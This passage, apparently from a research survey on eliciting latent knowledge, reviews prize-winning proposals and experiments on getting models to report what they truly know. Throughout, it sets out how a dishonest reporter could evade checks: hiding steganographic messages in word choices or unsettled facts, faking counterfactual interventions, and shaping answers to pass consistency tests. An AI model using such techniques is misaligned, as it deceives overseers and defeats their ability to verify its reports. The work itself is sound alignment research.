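where U is how much better the second model does with the answers than without them. The most common task was to guess the predictor's activations. In other versions, the second model predicted later footage or acted in the physical world, for instance by attacking or defending the sensors. It might receive only a few answers, or question the reporter for as long as it liked. The Alignment Research Center lists sixteen individuals and teams among the prize winners in this group, more than in any other.

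The idea is most plausible when the second model has little computing power. An answer drawn with a random seed reveals something about the seed, but recovering the activations from the answer may take far more computation than the second model has. The model can use an honest report that a thief has put up a screen without any such decoding.

However, the reporter can also send the second model information in a simple code hidden in innocent-looking answers, which is called steganography. If an answer has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, the choice of synonyms can carry ten bits without changing the meaning. The reporter can also give arbitrary answers where people don't know the truth, so a hundred yes-or-no answers can carry 100 bits. If the true answers were as lopsided as the guard's choice of door, honest answers to the same questions would carry only about 47 bits.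 The judges thought that such channels were essentially always available, and gave honorable mentions to proposals that failed in this way.

Stronger entries limited how much hidden information the reporter's answers could carry. Some asked only questions with few possible answers, or removed everything from an answer except its meaning. Others required the answers to be consistent. If the reporter says that the guard left by the left-hand door, its answers about that door's lock, the lights in the corridor and the guard's next appearance all have to fit that claim. A dishonest reporter then has to find a consistent story that both encodes the hidden message and looks natural to people, which could take much more computation than making up unrelated answers.

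The counterexample to these entries assumes that the reporter can find such stories with little computation. The reporter could put the message into facts that affect nothing else people ask about, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Developers can leave out questions about the Moon, but the footage also leaves some facts about the vault unsettled, especially if someone may have tampered with the camera. If the footage could be fake, many stories about what happened in the vault are consistent with it. The footage doesn't settle whether anyone tampered with the camera either, so the reporter might answer that question according to what the code requires, although it is the question the owner most needs answered. It isn't clear that efficient encoding of this kind is possible in general. The judges counted that possibility as a substantial further assumption and awarded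 these entries prizes.

*elk sub note taking in internal rollouts* requires the reporter's answers to be useful to the AI system that produces them. The entry acknowledges that its biggest flaw is that apparently readable text can hide information.

Rewarding answers for being useful to a person instead doesn't help. Suppose people use the answers to predict the footage, and a thief takes the diamond behind a screen. Someone told that the diamond is gone will expect to see an empty pedestal, but the camera will show a diamond. The simulator's answer, that the diamond is safe, leads to the correct prediction. The simulator must first compute the later footage, which takes time, but penalizing that time leads back to the reporter that stops as soon as it has predicted what people will believe.

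One entrant reversed the direction of the guess. A generator learns to produce the predictor's activations z from a question Q and its answer A. To answer a new question, the system tries every possible answer and chooses the one that makes the observed activations most probable:

P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

People supply the answers, so the answers cannot carry a code. The entrant argued that the generator has to produce activations for both the real diamond and its image on camera, so working out what people believe would only add computation. A critic replied that the generator might produce the camera tampering before the theft. An undetectable hack that makes the diamond look safe is more likely if people will answer "yes" than if they will answer "no". After producing the hack, the generator could stop treating the answer as evidence about the diamond, and "yes" would still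 be the more probable answer. The entrant objected that training would not teach the generator to do this, because people are always right in the training data. The critic thought the counterexample would work but had not written it out formally, and found this proposal harder to defeat than a penalty on late variables.

### Forecasts that pass through human concepts

Developers could also make the forecast depend on the reporter. One prize-winning entry divides the network into two parts. The first receives the observations and answers questions about them, and the second receives only the answers and forecasts the rest of the video. The forecasting part learns by trial and error which questions to ask. Developers also train the answering part on human labels, to keep its answers close to ordinary language. An answering part that imitates people passes on less of its information than a translator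 would, because it leaves out anything people have not understood. This makes the forecast worse in every episode where the missing information matters.

The entrants described two ways around this. The answering part could hide messages in its answers, or the forecasting part could ask "What was the input?" and do all the work itself. The entrants proposed penalising long or unpredictable answers, and training an adversary to detect questions and answers that no person would write. A narrow channel may make the forecasts worse than those of an ordinary predictor. The entrants hoped that a summary in human terms would be enough for good forecasts. This seems plausible for forecasting whether a diamond will be visible, but less so for events that depend on things people have no concept of.

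The Alignment Research Center considers a looser arrangement, in which the predictor keeps its own way of reasoning but can delegate some of the work. The predictor runs until it reaches a state S, which the reporter translates into a state S′ of the human's model of the world. Another AI system, which reasons well within that model, works out what follows from S′. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor combines it with S to finish its forecast. A translator supplies new information this way and can save the predictor some work, while a simulator provides no benefit because it has to do the human's reasoning itself before it can fill in S′.

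One detailed version divides n steps of computation between a predictor and a frozen imitation of a person, which gets a share p of them. The predictor runs for n(1 − p)/2 steps, then an encoder writes the predictor's conclusions into the imitated person's mind, which runs for pn steps. A decoder returns the results to the predictor, which runs for the remaining n(1 − p)/2 steps. The encoder then writes the predictor's final conclusions into the imitated mind again, and the reporter reads the answer from there.

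An encoder could translate faithfully in the middle, where this helps the forecast, but imitate a person at the end. To prevent this, the designer varies p and the time of the handover at random. In training, the imitated person also thinks for a while before the reporter asks anything. Ideally, the encoder then can't distinguish whether its output will be used for thinking or reporting. After training, developers could set p to zero during the forecast, so the system would use all its thinking time for its own reasoning and the imitated person only for the answer.

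The designer regards another case as a definite counterexample. The encoder could predict what extra, imaginary cameras would show and give those pictures to the imitated person. In training, the pictures convey the situation so well that the person's thinking time is about as useful as it would be after a faithful translation. Later, a thief uses a trick that would fool the imaginary cameras too. The encoder still gives an accurate account of what they would show, and the imitated person wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe.

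Another flaw is that the encoder might imitate people just well enough to get the right answers, and use the rest of the imitated mind to store the predictor's own calculations. It might also mislead the imitated person because the resulting mistakes, once decoded, improve the forecast more than a faithful account would. The designer estimated a 90 per cent chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

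The Alignment Research Center's own counterexample is an extreme case of this. In it, the predictor needs the result of some long computation. The reporter could describe a world with a computer in the corner running this computation, where everything that happens next depends on the computer's output. The AI system that reasons in human terms would then have to run the computation to predict what happens next. This would be close to the best possible use of that system, but the world the reporter describes would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

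### Answers that change smoothly

Another family of proposals compares the reporter's answers about similar situations. The Alignment Research Center credits the idea to Sam Marks, who received $20,000 for a proposal in the contest's first round, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief puts up a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then in 0.5, then in 0.25, and so on. By the tenth theft, this takes about 2 milliseconds. If the camera records 300 frames a second, the screen can go up between two frames without anyone seeing it happen. In the ninth theft, it takes about 4 milliseconds, so at least one frame shows the screen going up. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine cases, but that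 it is safe in the tenth.

Even if small changes in the world cause only small changes in the footage, the explanation that people find most plausible can change suddenly. Developers could therefore pick pairs of episodes with similar predictor activations and penalise the reporter if its answers differ a lot. They could limit the test to questions whose answers people expect to change smoothly, such as the positions of objects.

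Rewarding continuity fails if similar activations in the predictor can represent very different situations. For example, a predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes its meaning. The translator's answers would then change abruptly wherever that word appeared, while a simulator's answers could be smoother.

Developers might train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for instance by requiring a slight change in the representation to produce only a slight change in the footage or the next moment's state. It isn't clear that such a representation always exists. The world also contains real discontinuities. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it clears a ridge, and therefore where it is a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found a definition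 of continuity under which the translator reliably scored better than the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues discuss two earlier ideas of this sort. The first is to learn a measure of distance between possible worlds, under which a world moves only a short distance from one moment to the next and nearby worlds respond similarly to every input. They share the intuition behind this idea but could not turn it into a promising method. The second, based on bisimulation, matches states in two models of the world when the states behave alike. This gives the wrong translation if tampering makes a robbed vault look and behave like a safe one, because the best match for the robbed vault is then the safe one.

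### Answers that fit together across episodes

A person who sees many of the reporter's answers at once may notice a pattern that no single answer reveals. Suppose tampering occurs in two episodes with nearly the same actions and footage, but is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that episode may be describing what people can detect. Christiano and colleagues also discuss a less obvious pattern.

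In one example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. The vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping it, and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors to hide it. In some episodes, the vault's actions have an innocuous-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and puts the chance of tampering, given X, at 49 per cent. People can see X but don't know what it does, so they leave the chance at 1 per cent. They expect the diamond to look safe in 2 per cent of the episodes with X, while the predictor correctly forecasts about 50 per cent.

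Whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator infers that either the vault stopped the theft or someone tampered with the sensors. People consider the two about equally likely and have little reason to think both happened. The direct translator reports the predictor's own figures, in which the two events are independent. In 10,000 episodes with property X, the reports would be roughly as follows.

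| Reported event | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 2,500 | 4,900 |
| Diamond really safe | 2,500 | 100 |
| Both | 25 | 49 |
| Both, if the two events were independent | 625 | 49 |

Christiano and colleagues put the simulator's figure for both events at 0.5 per cent, or 50 episodes. That appears to be the proportion among only the half of episodes where the diamond looks safe. Either way, the simulator's reports contain a strong negative correlation that the translator's lack.

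People can apply this test without understanding X by counting how often the diamond looks safe when X is present. If it looks safe more often than they expected, a simulator's reports should show a negative correlation, and if it looks safe less often, a positive one. Developers then penalise the correlation they would expect from a simulator. The translator's events might not be independent, since the vault may have the resources for only one of them, but the simulator's correlation will still be more negative.

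The test gives a dishonest reporter more to compute, because a convincing answer about one episode depends on its answers about others. If developers choose the sets of episodes at random, the reporter doesn't know which others matter, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say to a questioner. Two provers who can't communicate have to agree on a story without either knowing what the questioner asked the other, and in general they can't do this even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for a much wider range of problems when there are two provers.

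Even so, a simulator might pass the test by correcting its reports. It would start from the human's conclusions, look for properties like X that produce suspicious correlations, and adjust its answers to push each correlation the other way while still fitting the footage. To choose the direction, it would need information about where people's expectations about the footage are wrong. Getting this by running the predictor on many inputs would be slow, but the simulator could instead use a model only slightly better than the human's. Suppose the human's net has N variables, the intermediate model has 2N and the predictor has 10¹²N. A thousand runs of the intermediate model would then involve only 2,000N variables, while a translator that reads one in every hundred of the predictor's variables reads 10¹⁰N.

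One reader objected that an intermediate model so close in size to the human's would miss most of the information in the predictor. It would fail the test wherever the tampering was too unusual for it to detect, and developers could weight the penalty to favour the translator. The reply was that the cheating reporter can do slightly worse and still win, because it saves so much time. The largest correlations should also come from people's largest errors, which even a slightly better model would probably detect. The reader expected such a model to correct only a small fraction of the errors. Who is right depends on how the errors are distributed between large and small, which the example doesn't settle.

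A heavier penalty might not favor the translator anyway. People have systematically mistaken expectations, so true answers will sometimes look inconsistent to them. A reporter that adjusts its answers to suit the test can then look more consistent than an honest one. More generally, Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks alone would determine the truth. They say their argument is far from conclusive and think some check might still give the translator a large advantage in computing time. Researchers have since tested consistency losses on language models.

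Consistency between several reporters is a weaker test. Developers could train many reporters on different data or with different random seeds and keep those that agree. But agreement only helps if some of the reporters already translate what the model knows, and those that simulate human answers may well be the majority.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. A predictor might have one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. The translator's answers would be consistent because of that connection, while the simulator's would be consistent because it searches for stories that people find consistent. If developers could trace such reasons, they could train a reporter together with the reason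 for its consistency, and prefer the simpler reason or the one that depends on facts about the predictor. The researchers said they could not yet define what a reason is. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to a diamond that looks the same in two successive frames. Normally it looks the same because its atoms haven't moved, but if a robber has swapped it for a fake between the frames, it looks the same because the robber copied its appearance.

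### Reporters that grow with their predictors

The objectives so far are meant to find a translator for a predictor that is already complex. Three prize-winning entries instead start with a simple predictor, M₁, and train a series of more complex ones up to M_N, each with its own reporter. They penalise only the difference between each reporter and the one before it. For M₁, translation may well be the simplest way to answer questions. At each later step, replacing the translator with a simulator takes at least a certain number of bits, while a small improvement in the predictor should require only a small update to the translator.

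Suppose, for illustration, that a simulator takes 2 million bits and the final translation takes 10 million. A penalty on total size selects the simulator. But if the translation grows over 100 steps of 100,000 bits each, then at every step, updating it takes a twentieth as many bits as switching to the simulator. Many machine learning researchers hope that, in practice, a system that is honest early in training will similarly stay honest because each step needs only a small change.

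The difficulty comes when the predictor learns a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start with rules for gliders and later learn the rules for cells. It could phase in the second method by averaging the two forecasts, giving the new one a small weight at first. The predictor's output then changes smoothly, but the translator needs an entire second translation as soon as the new method has any weight. If that translation takes 3 million bits, adding a simulator for the new method takes fewer. The result is likely to be a mixed reporter that translates or imitates depending on how the predictor represents a fact.

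A predictor might use both methods together and translate between them internally. For instance, it might convert gliders into cells to model an important region in more detail. The reporter could then reuse this translation. But the Alignment Research Center is concerned with cases where translation takes more bits than either method of prediction. Such a predictor would probably improve its forecasts more by using those bits for the new method until that method replaced the old one.

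Some entrants instead proposed a sequence of evaluators, each more careful than the last. A model trained to match the first few might go on to answer as an ideal evaluator would. It might also learn to imitate a single evaluator who is somewhat better than any in training but can still miss some tampering. Labelling each example with the evaluator's position in the sequence forces the model to reproduce every evaluator's mistakes, so imitating a single evaluator no longer works. But the model would then probably learn how the developers produce labels for each position. A position far beyond those they could produce labels for would have no sensible meaning, and the likeliest explanation for it might be a data-entry mistake.

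### Answers about what would have happened

Abram Demski's prize-winning entry tests whether the reporter's answers correspond to causes inside the predictor. A person questions the reporter about an episode and chooses an answer to change, for example by asking what would have happened if a door had been open. An algorithm searches for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter say the door was open. The predictor then recalculates everything that depends on the changed variables. The reporter answers more questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

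With a translator, the algorithm changes the predictor's variables for the door, and the predictor calculates that an alarm sounds and a guard arrives. With a simple simulator, the algorithm would probably have to change the finished footage, leaving the predictor nothing to recalculate. The simulator would explain the altered footage as a person would, perhaps by reporting that someone had picked the lock earlier. A person who had asked only about the open door could notice that the door's past had changed too.

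The test works best when the reporter is local, meaning each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. The Alignment Research Center doubts a local reporter is possible in general, because a predictor may store the same kind of fact in a different place each time.

A non-local reporter can also fake the intervention. It can use one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. If the signal is normal, the reporter imitates a person who has seen the footage. If the signal has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the door had been open", and imitates a person answering questions on that assumption. Altering the signal changes the predictor's state much less than realistically opening the door in its model would, so the algorithm selects that alteration. The reporter's later answers then match what a person would expect to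 follow from an open door, so they pass every check.

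## Experiments with objectives that do not trust the labels

In 2021, Christiano called for experiments on whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check its answers will also do so where they can't (*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*). Researchers have since tested objectives that use no labels, and others that let a model overrule the labels it gets. Each result's relevance to ELK depends on whether the test can distinguish the truth from what a labeller would say, and whether people could have checked the answers themselves.

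### Holding out one kind of question

Christiano's example is a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. People train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar and the meanings of words, but are assumed to be unable to judge tone. The model uses tone to predict French text, so it has some information about tone. The experiment tests whether its answers will include that information. Bilingual people, who supplied no labels about tone during training, then grade the answers. Tone may be harder than grammar, so Christiano suggested comparing the model with one that had also trained on tone.

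He wanted to divide the questions into three to five categories, not a thousand. Developers of a very capable system would also have only a few: questions people can answer quickly, questions that need careful thought, questions where only a thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and questions people never get right. The model would have to generalise from the first three categories to the last.

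Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not produce good answers in a third. He thought it more likely to work if people also rewarded plausible answers in the third. For example, someone who can't judge tone can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about whether the author is angry or sad. Rewarding plausibility would leave only models that tell the truth or invent convincing answers. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* objected that optimising for plausible answers needn't produce correct ones, and that this could mask the problem.

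Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance of a strong positive result. Even such a result would be weak evidence about superhuman systems, because honest answers about French resemble text the model saw in pretraining. He thought a system that plays StarCraft and learns to explain the game would be a better test. He also didn't expect a model like GPT-3 to become a human simulator, so if it generalised badly, the cause would probably be something more ordinary.

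### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's knowledge without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The researchers turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the first a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. The loss for the pair is

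[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term checks consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make this term zero by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the smaller of the two probabilities. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

A probe could also reach zero loss by detecting whether a statement ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activations, and did the same for the "No" statements. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's output means "true", so for their evaluation they chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

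The CCS experiments covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent.

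The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the CCS probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This test distinguishes a model's output from the information in its activations, but not the truth from human opinion. People could answer all the questions, so a probe that detected what a well-informed person would say would have scored just as well.

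### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss doesn't single out knowledge. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and let a probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is [1 − 1]² + 0² = 0 when h is 1 and [0 − 0]² + 0² = 0 when h is 0. The rule could be "the answer is yes", "a labeller would answer yes" or something unrelated to the question.

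Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect feedback doesn't cover CCS, which uses no feedback, but here too inductive bias determines which of the perfectly fitting solutions training finds. Farquhar and colleagues note that their proof shows only that these solutions exist. A simple probe may be unable to represent some of them, and training may not find them.

Their experiments show that training does find such features. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews, then trained probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. With the original prompts, the probes distinguished positive from negative reviews well. With the added words, their accuracy at this fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had instead learned to distinguish "Banana" from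 "Shed" perfectly.

The next experiment is closer to the human simulator. Each prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and mostly ignored the review. In another experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, and explained that she answered those wrongly because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not state her answer for the final text. When that text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer she would give. Two other unsupervised methods mostly remained accurate.

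Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not have detected Alice's beliefs. In the film review experiment, a probe could have succeeded by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the statement. The result therefore shows that something other than the truth can satisfy the loss, but it is weaker evidence that the model was simulating a person.

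Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency checks to have the same weakness, because the beliefs of a simulated person can be consistent too. Burns had suggested that only a few features of a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

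The consistency term may not be responsible for most of CCS's success. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which has no consistency term and finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair that groups similar pairs and subtracts each group's average separately. This removes a distraction, such as the difference between "Banana" and "Shed", only if the groups match that distraction.

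### Letting a student overrule its teacher

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used labels that they knew to be unreliable. They trained a small language model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for a person and the large one for a system that knows more than people do. To measure how far the student overcomes its teacher's limitations, they calculate the performance gap recovered:

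gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For instance, if the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and the task of predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, even with ordinary training on the teachers' labels. But on the ChatGPT task, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap.

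To discourage students from copying mistakes, the researchers added a confidence term to the usual loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, teacher's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, which is high when the student gives a low probability to the target answer. The second target is the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student's own answer counts.

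Together, the two terms act like a single target between the teacher's label and the student's answer. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student leans towards "no". With α at 0.25, the combined target for "yes" is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, so training moves the student towards the teacher's answer. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.35, and the student can keep answering "no". The formula doesn't refer to the truth, so if the student's first inclination were to predict what the teacher would say, the confidence term would strengthen that inclination.

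The confidence term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent on the language tasks with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and no method the researchers tried worked in every setting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested several changes to the training in its own weak-to-strong experiments. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

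The confidence term reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. Under ordinary training, students in many cases agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some of the teachers' errors. The confidence term reduced agreement mainly on examples the teachers had got wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched their teachers' labels.

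Students also became worse if they trained for too long. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the ChatGPT task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the correct answers, rather than when it best matched the teacher's labels, increased the gap recovered by 15 percentage points under ordinary training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence term. Developers could not use this method for questions nobody can answer, because they would have no correct answers to compare against. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also warns that excessive training makes the strong model overfit to weak supervision.

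The researchers know where the teacher is wrong, so this design clearly separates the truth from what the labeller would say. The labels exceed the teacher's ability, but people could check the answers. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer errors, perhaps because it is hard for one network to reproduce another's mistakes. They warn that human errors may be much easier to imitate, since future models will probably have a good representation of how people behave. Their students had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

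### Faked measurements and an unreliable character

Burns and colleagues list a measurement tampering benchmark by Roger and colleagues (2023) among the empirical work on ELK. It is a text version of the SmartVault. Each example describes a situation and includes several measurements, like sensor readings, of whether some outcome occurred. In some examples, every measurement is positive because the outcome really occurred, and in others because something faked the measurements. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the researchers then test whether a detector can tell real outcomes from faked measurements. They also supply trusted examples without tampering.

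A model that only predicts measurements gives the same answer in both cases, so the benchmark separates the truth from what the labels indicate. It does this more directly than the weak-to-strong experiments, where the teacher's errors come from lack of ability, not deception. However, the people who built the datasets knew the real outcomes, so the answers were still ones people could check.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. They then trained probes to detect correct answers from the models' activations on Alice's questions, and tested the probes on Bob's. The probes usually still identified the correct answer when the model output Bob's mistake, so the activations must have contained the correct answer as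 well.

The experiment separates the model's knowledge from its output for Bob, but it less clearly separates the truth from what a person would say, because Alice is always right. A probe that detected "what Alice would answer" would get the same score as one that detected the truth. Distinguishing the two would require Alice to make mistakes of her own on questions that the probe hadn't seen in training.

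### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a language model to produce its own training labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. It gives a set of labels the score

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

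Here yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to that label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is needed because labelling everything "true" would make each label easy to predict.

One example has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. To avoid contradictions, exactly one statement in each pair must be true. Four sets of labels meet this condition. The model favours the set that marks honesty and correct code as more harmless, because these labels fit a single concept it already has.

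The search typically begins with eight random labels. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. If the score rises, the search keeps the change. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but is less likely to as the search continues. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

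The ICM experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the mathematics task and the 70-billion-parameter version for the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | ICM | Training on reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Judging answers that involve common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
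| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

The reference labels are correct answers, except in the Alpaca task, where each is one person's judgment. CCS trains only a small probe, while ICM retrains the model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

In the misconceptions task, labels that match what many people wrongly believe would also be fairly coherent, but ICM mostly avoided them. People have already found these mistakes and written about them, so the result doesn't show what ICM would do with a mistake that nobody has noticed.

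The blog task comes closest to exceeding human ability. Five annotators were right about only 60 per cent of the pairs in a sample of 100, judged against the bloggers' own statements about their gender. ICM scored nearly 80 per cent, whereas it should have scored around 60 if it had recovered what the annotators would say. Its answers were therefore closer to the facts than to human judgment. This is good evidence on a narrow question, but the group of annotators was small and the model had millions of texts by men and women to learn from.

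Wen and colleagues also constructed a task in which the right answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. It can find a concept only if the concept is salient to the model, meaning that the model readily uses it to organise the examples. What a predictor has learned about a vault may not be salient in this way.

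In a larger experiment, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then used the labeled pairs to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's answers. They used this reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model scored both assistants' responses, so the comparison doesn't test whether the assistants reported truthfully.

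*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects ICM to penalties on description length. If a pretrained model serves as the prior, the most coherent behaviour is also the one with the shortest description. The paper proves that this kind of self-improvement works when the prior closely approximates the process that produced the data. The earlier problem for ELK remains, because a preference for short descriptions may favour imitation.

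### Stress tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the datasets in earlier experiments were too easy because the truth was usually the most salient feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had a definite answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1.

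They replaced ICM with a procedure that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. It repeatedly puts the model's own labels into the prompt as examples. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on easy questions with correct labels and applies it to hard ones. The easy questions were only about whether one number was larger than another.

In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense changed it by less than 2. Of these changes, the character's opinion therefore affected the methods most, and an opinion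 is also what a human simulator would report.

Another dataset contained political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles of many PCA probes.

In the test with unequal numbers of examples, the methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. Each method's score was how often it ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. A developer looking for rare sabotage would face a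 similar imbalance.

The last test mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. The researchers measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the mathematics. Equal confidence about both would give 50 per cent, and no method without special labels reached 60 per cent. The researchers admit that the mixture is unrealistic.

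Combining unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard generalisation, or using many probes together, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also tried the repair to CCS that normalises groups separately, though not on every dataset, and it didn't change their overall conclusions. They didn't test any method that retrains the model, such as the weak-to-strong confidence loss or the full version of ICM.

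In these datasets, people could check the answer wherever one existed. Canavan and colleagues point out that people could not do this if developers used such methods to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The method could then fail without anyone finding out until the consequences were catastrophic.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that describes a language model's activations in words without using labelled explanations. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it from the compressed form, which in this method is text. This resembles the contest entries that rewarded a reporter for helping a second model guess the predictor's activations. As in those entries, the text could carry a hidden code.

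## Experiments that train models to report on themselves

Developers can also train a language model on examples of honest answers about its own behavior, then ask it about topics the examples didn't cover. Honest answers to the training questions are weak evidence that the model is honest in general, because training rewarded those answers. A better test asks about something the model has a reason to conceal. For research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the most useful test would be one a model couldn't pass just by predicting what a labeller would judge to be true.

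### Admitting small errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make factual mistakes and then admit them, a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They started with 385 high-school questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one, and made a short conversation for each answer, 770 in all. In each conversation, the assistant gives the answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies accurately. They trained the model on both of the assistant's replies, so it learned to give some false answers as well as to admit them.

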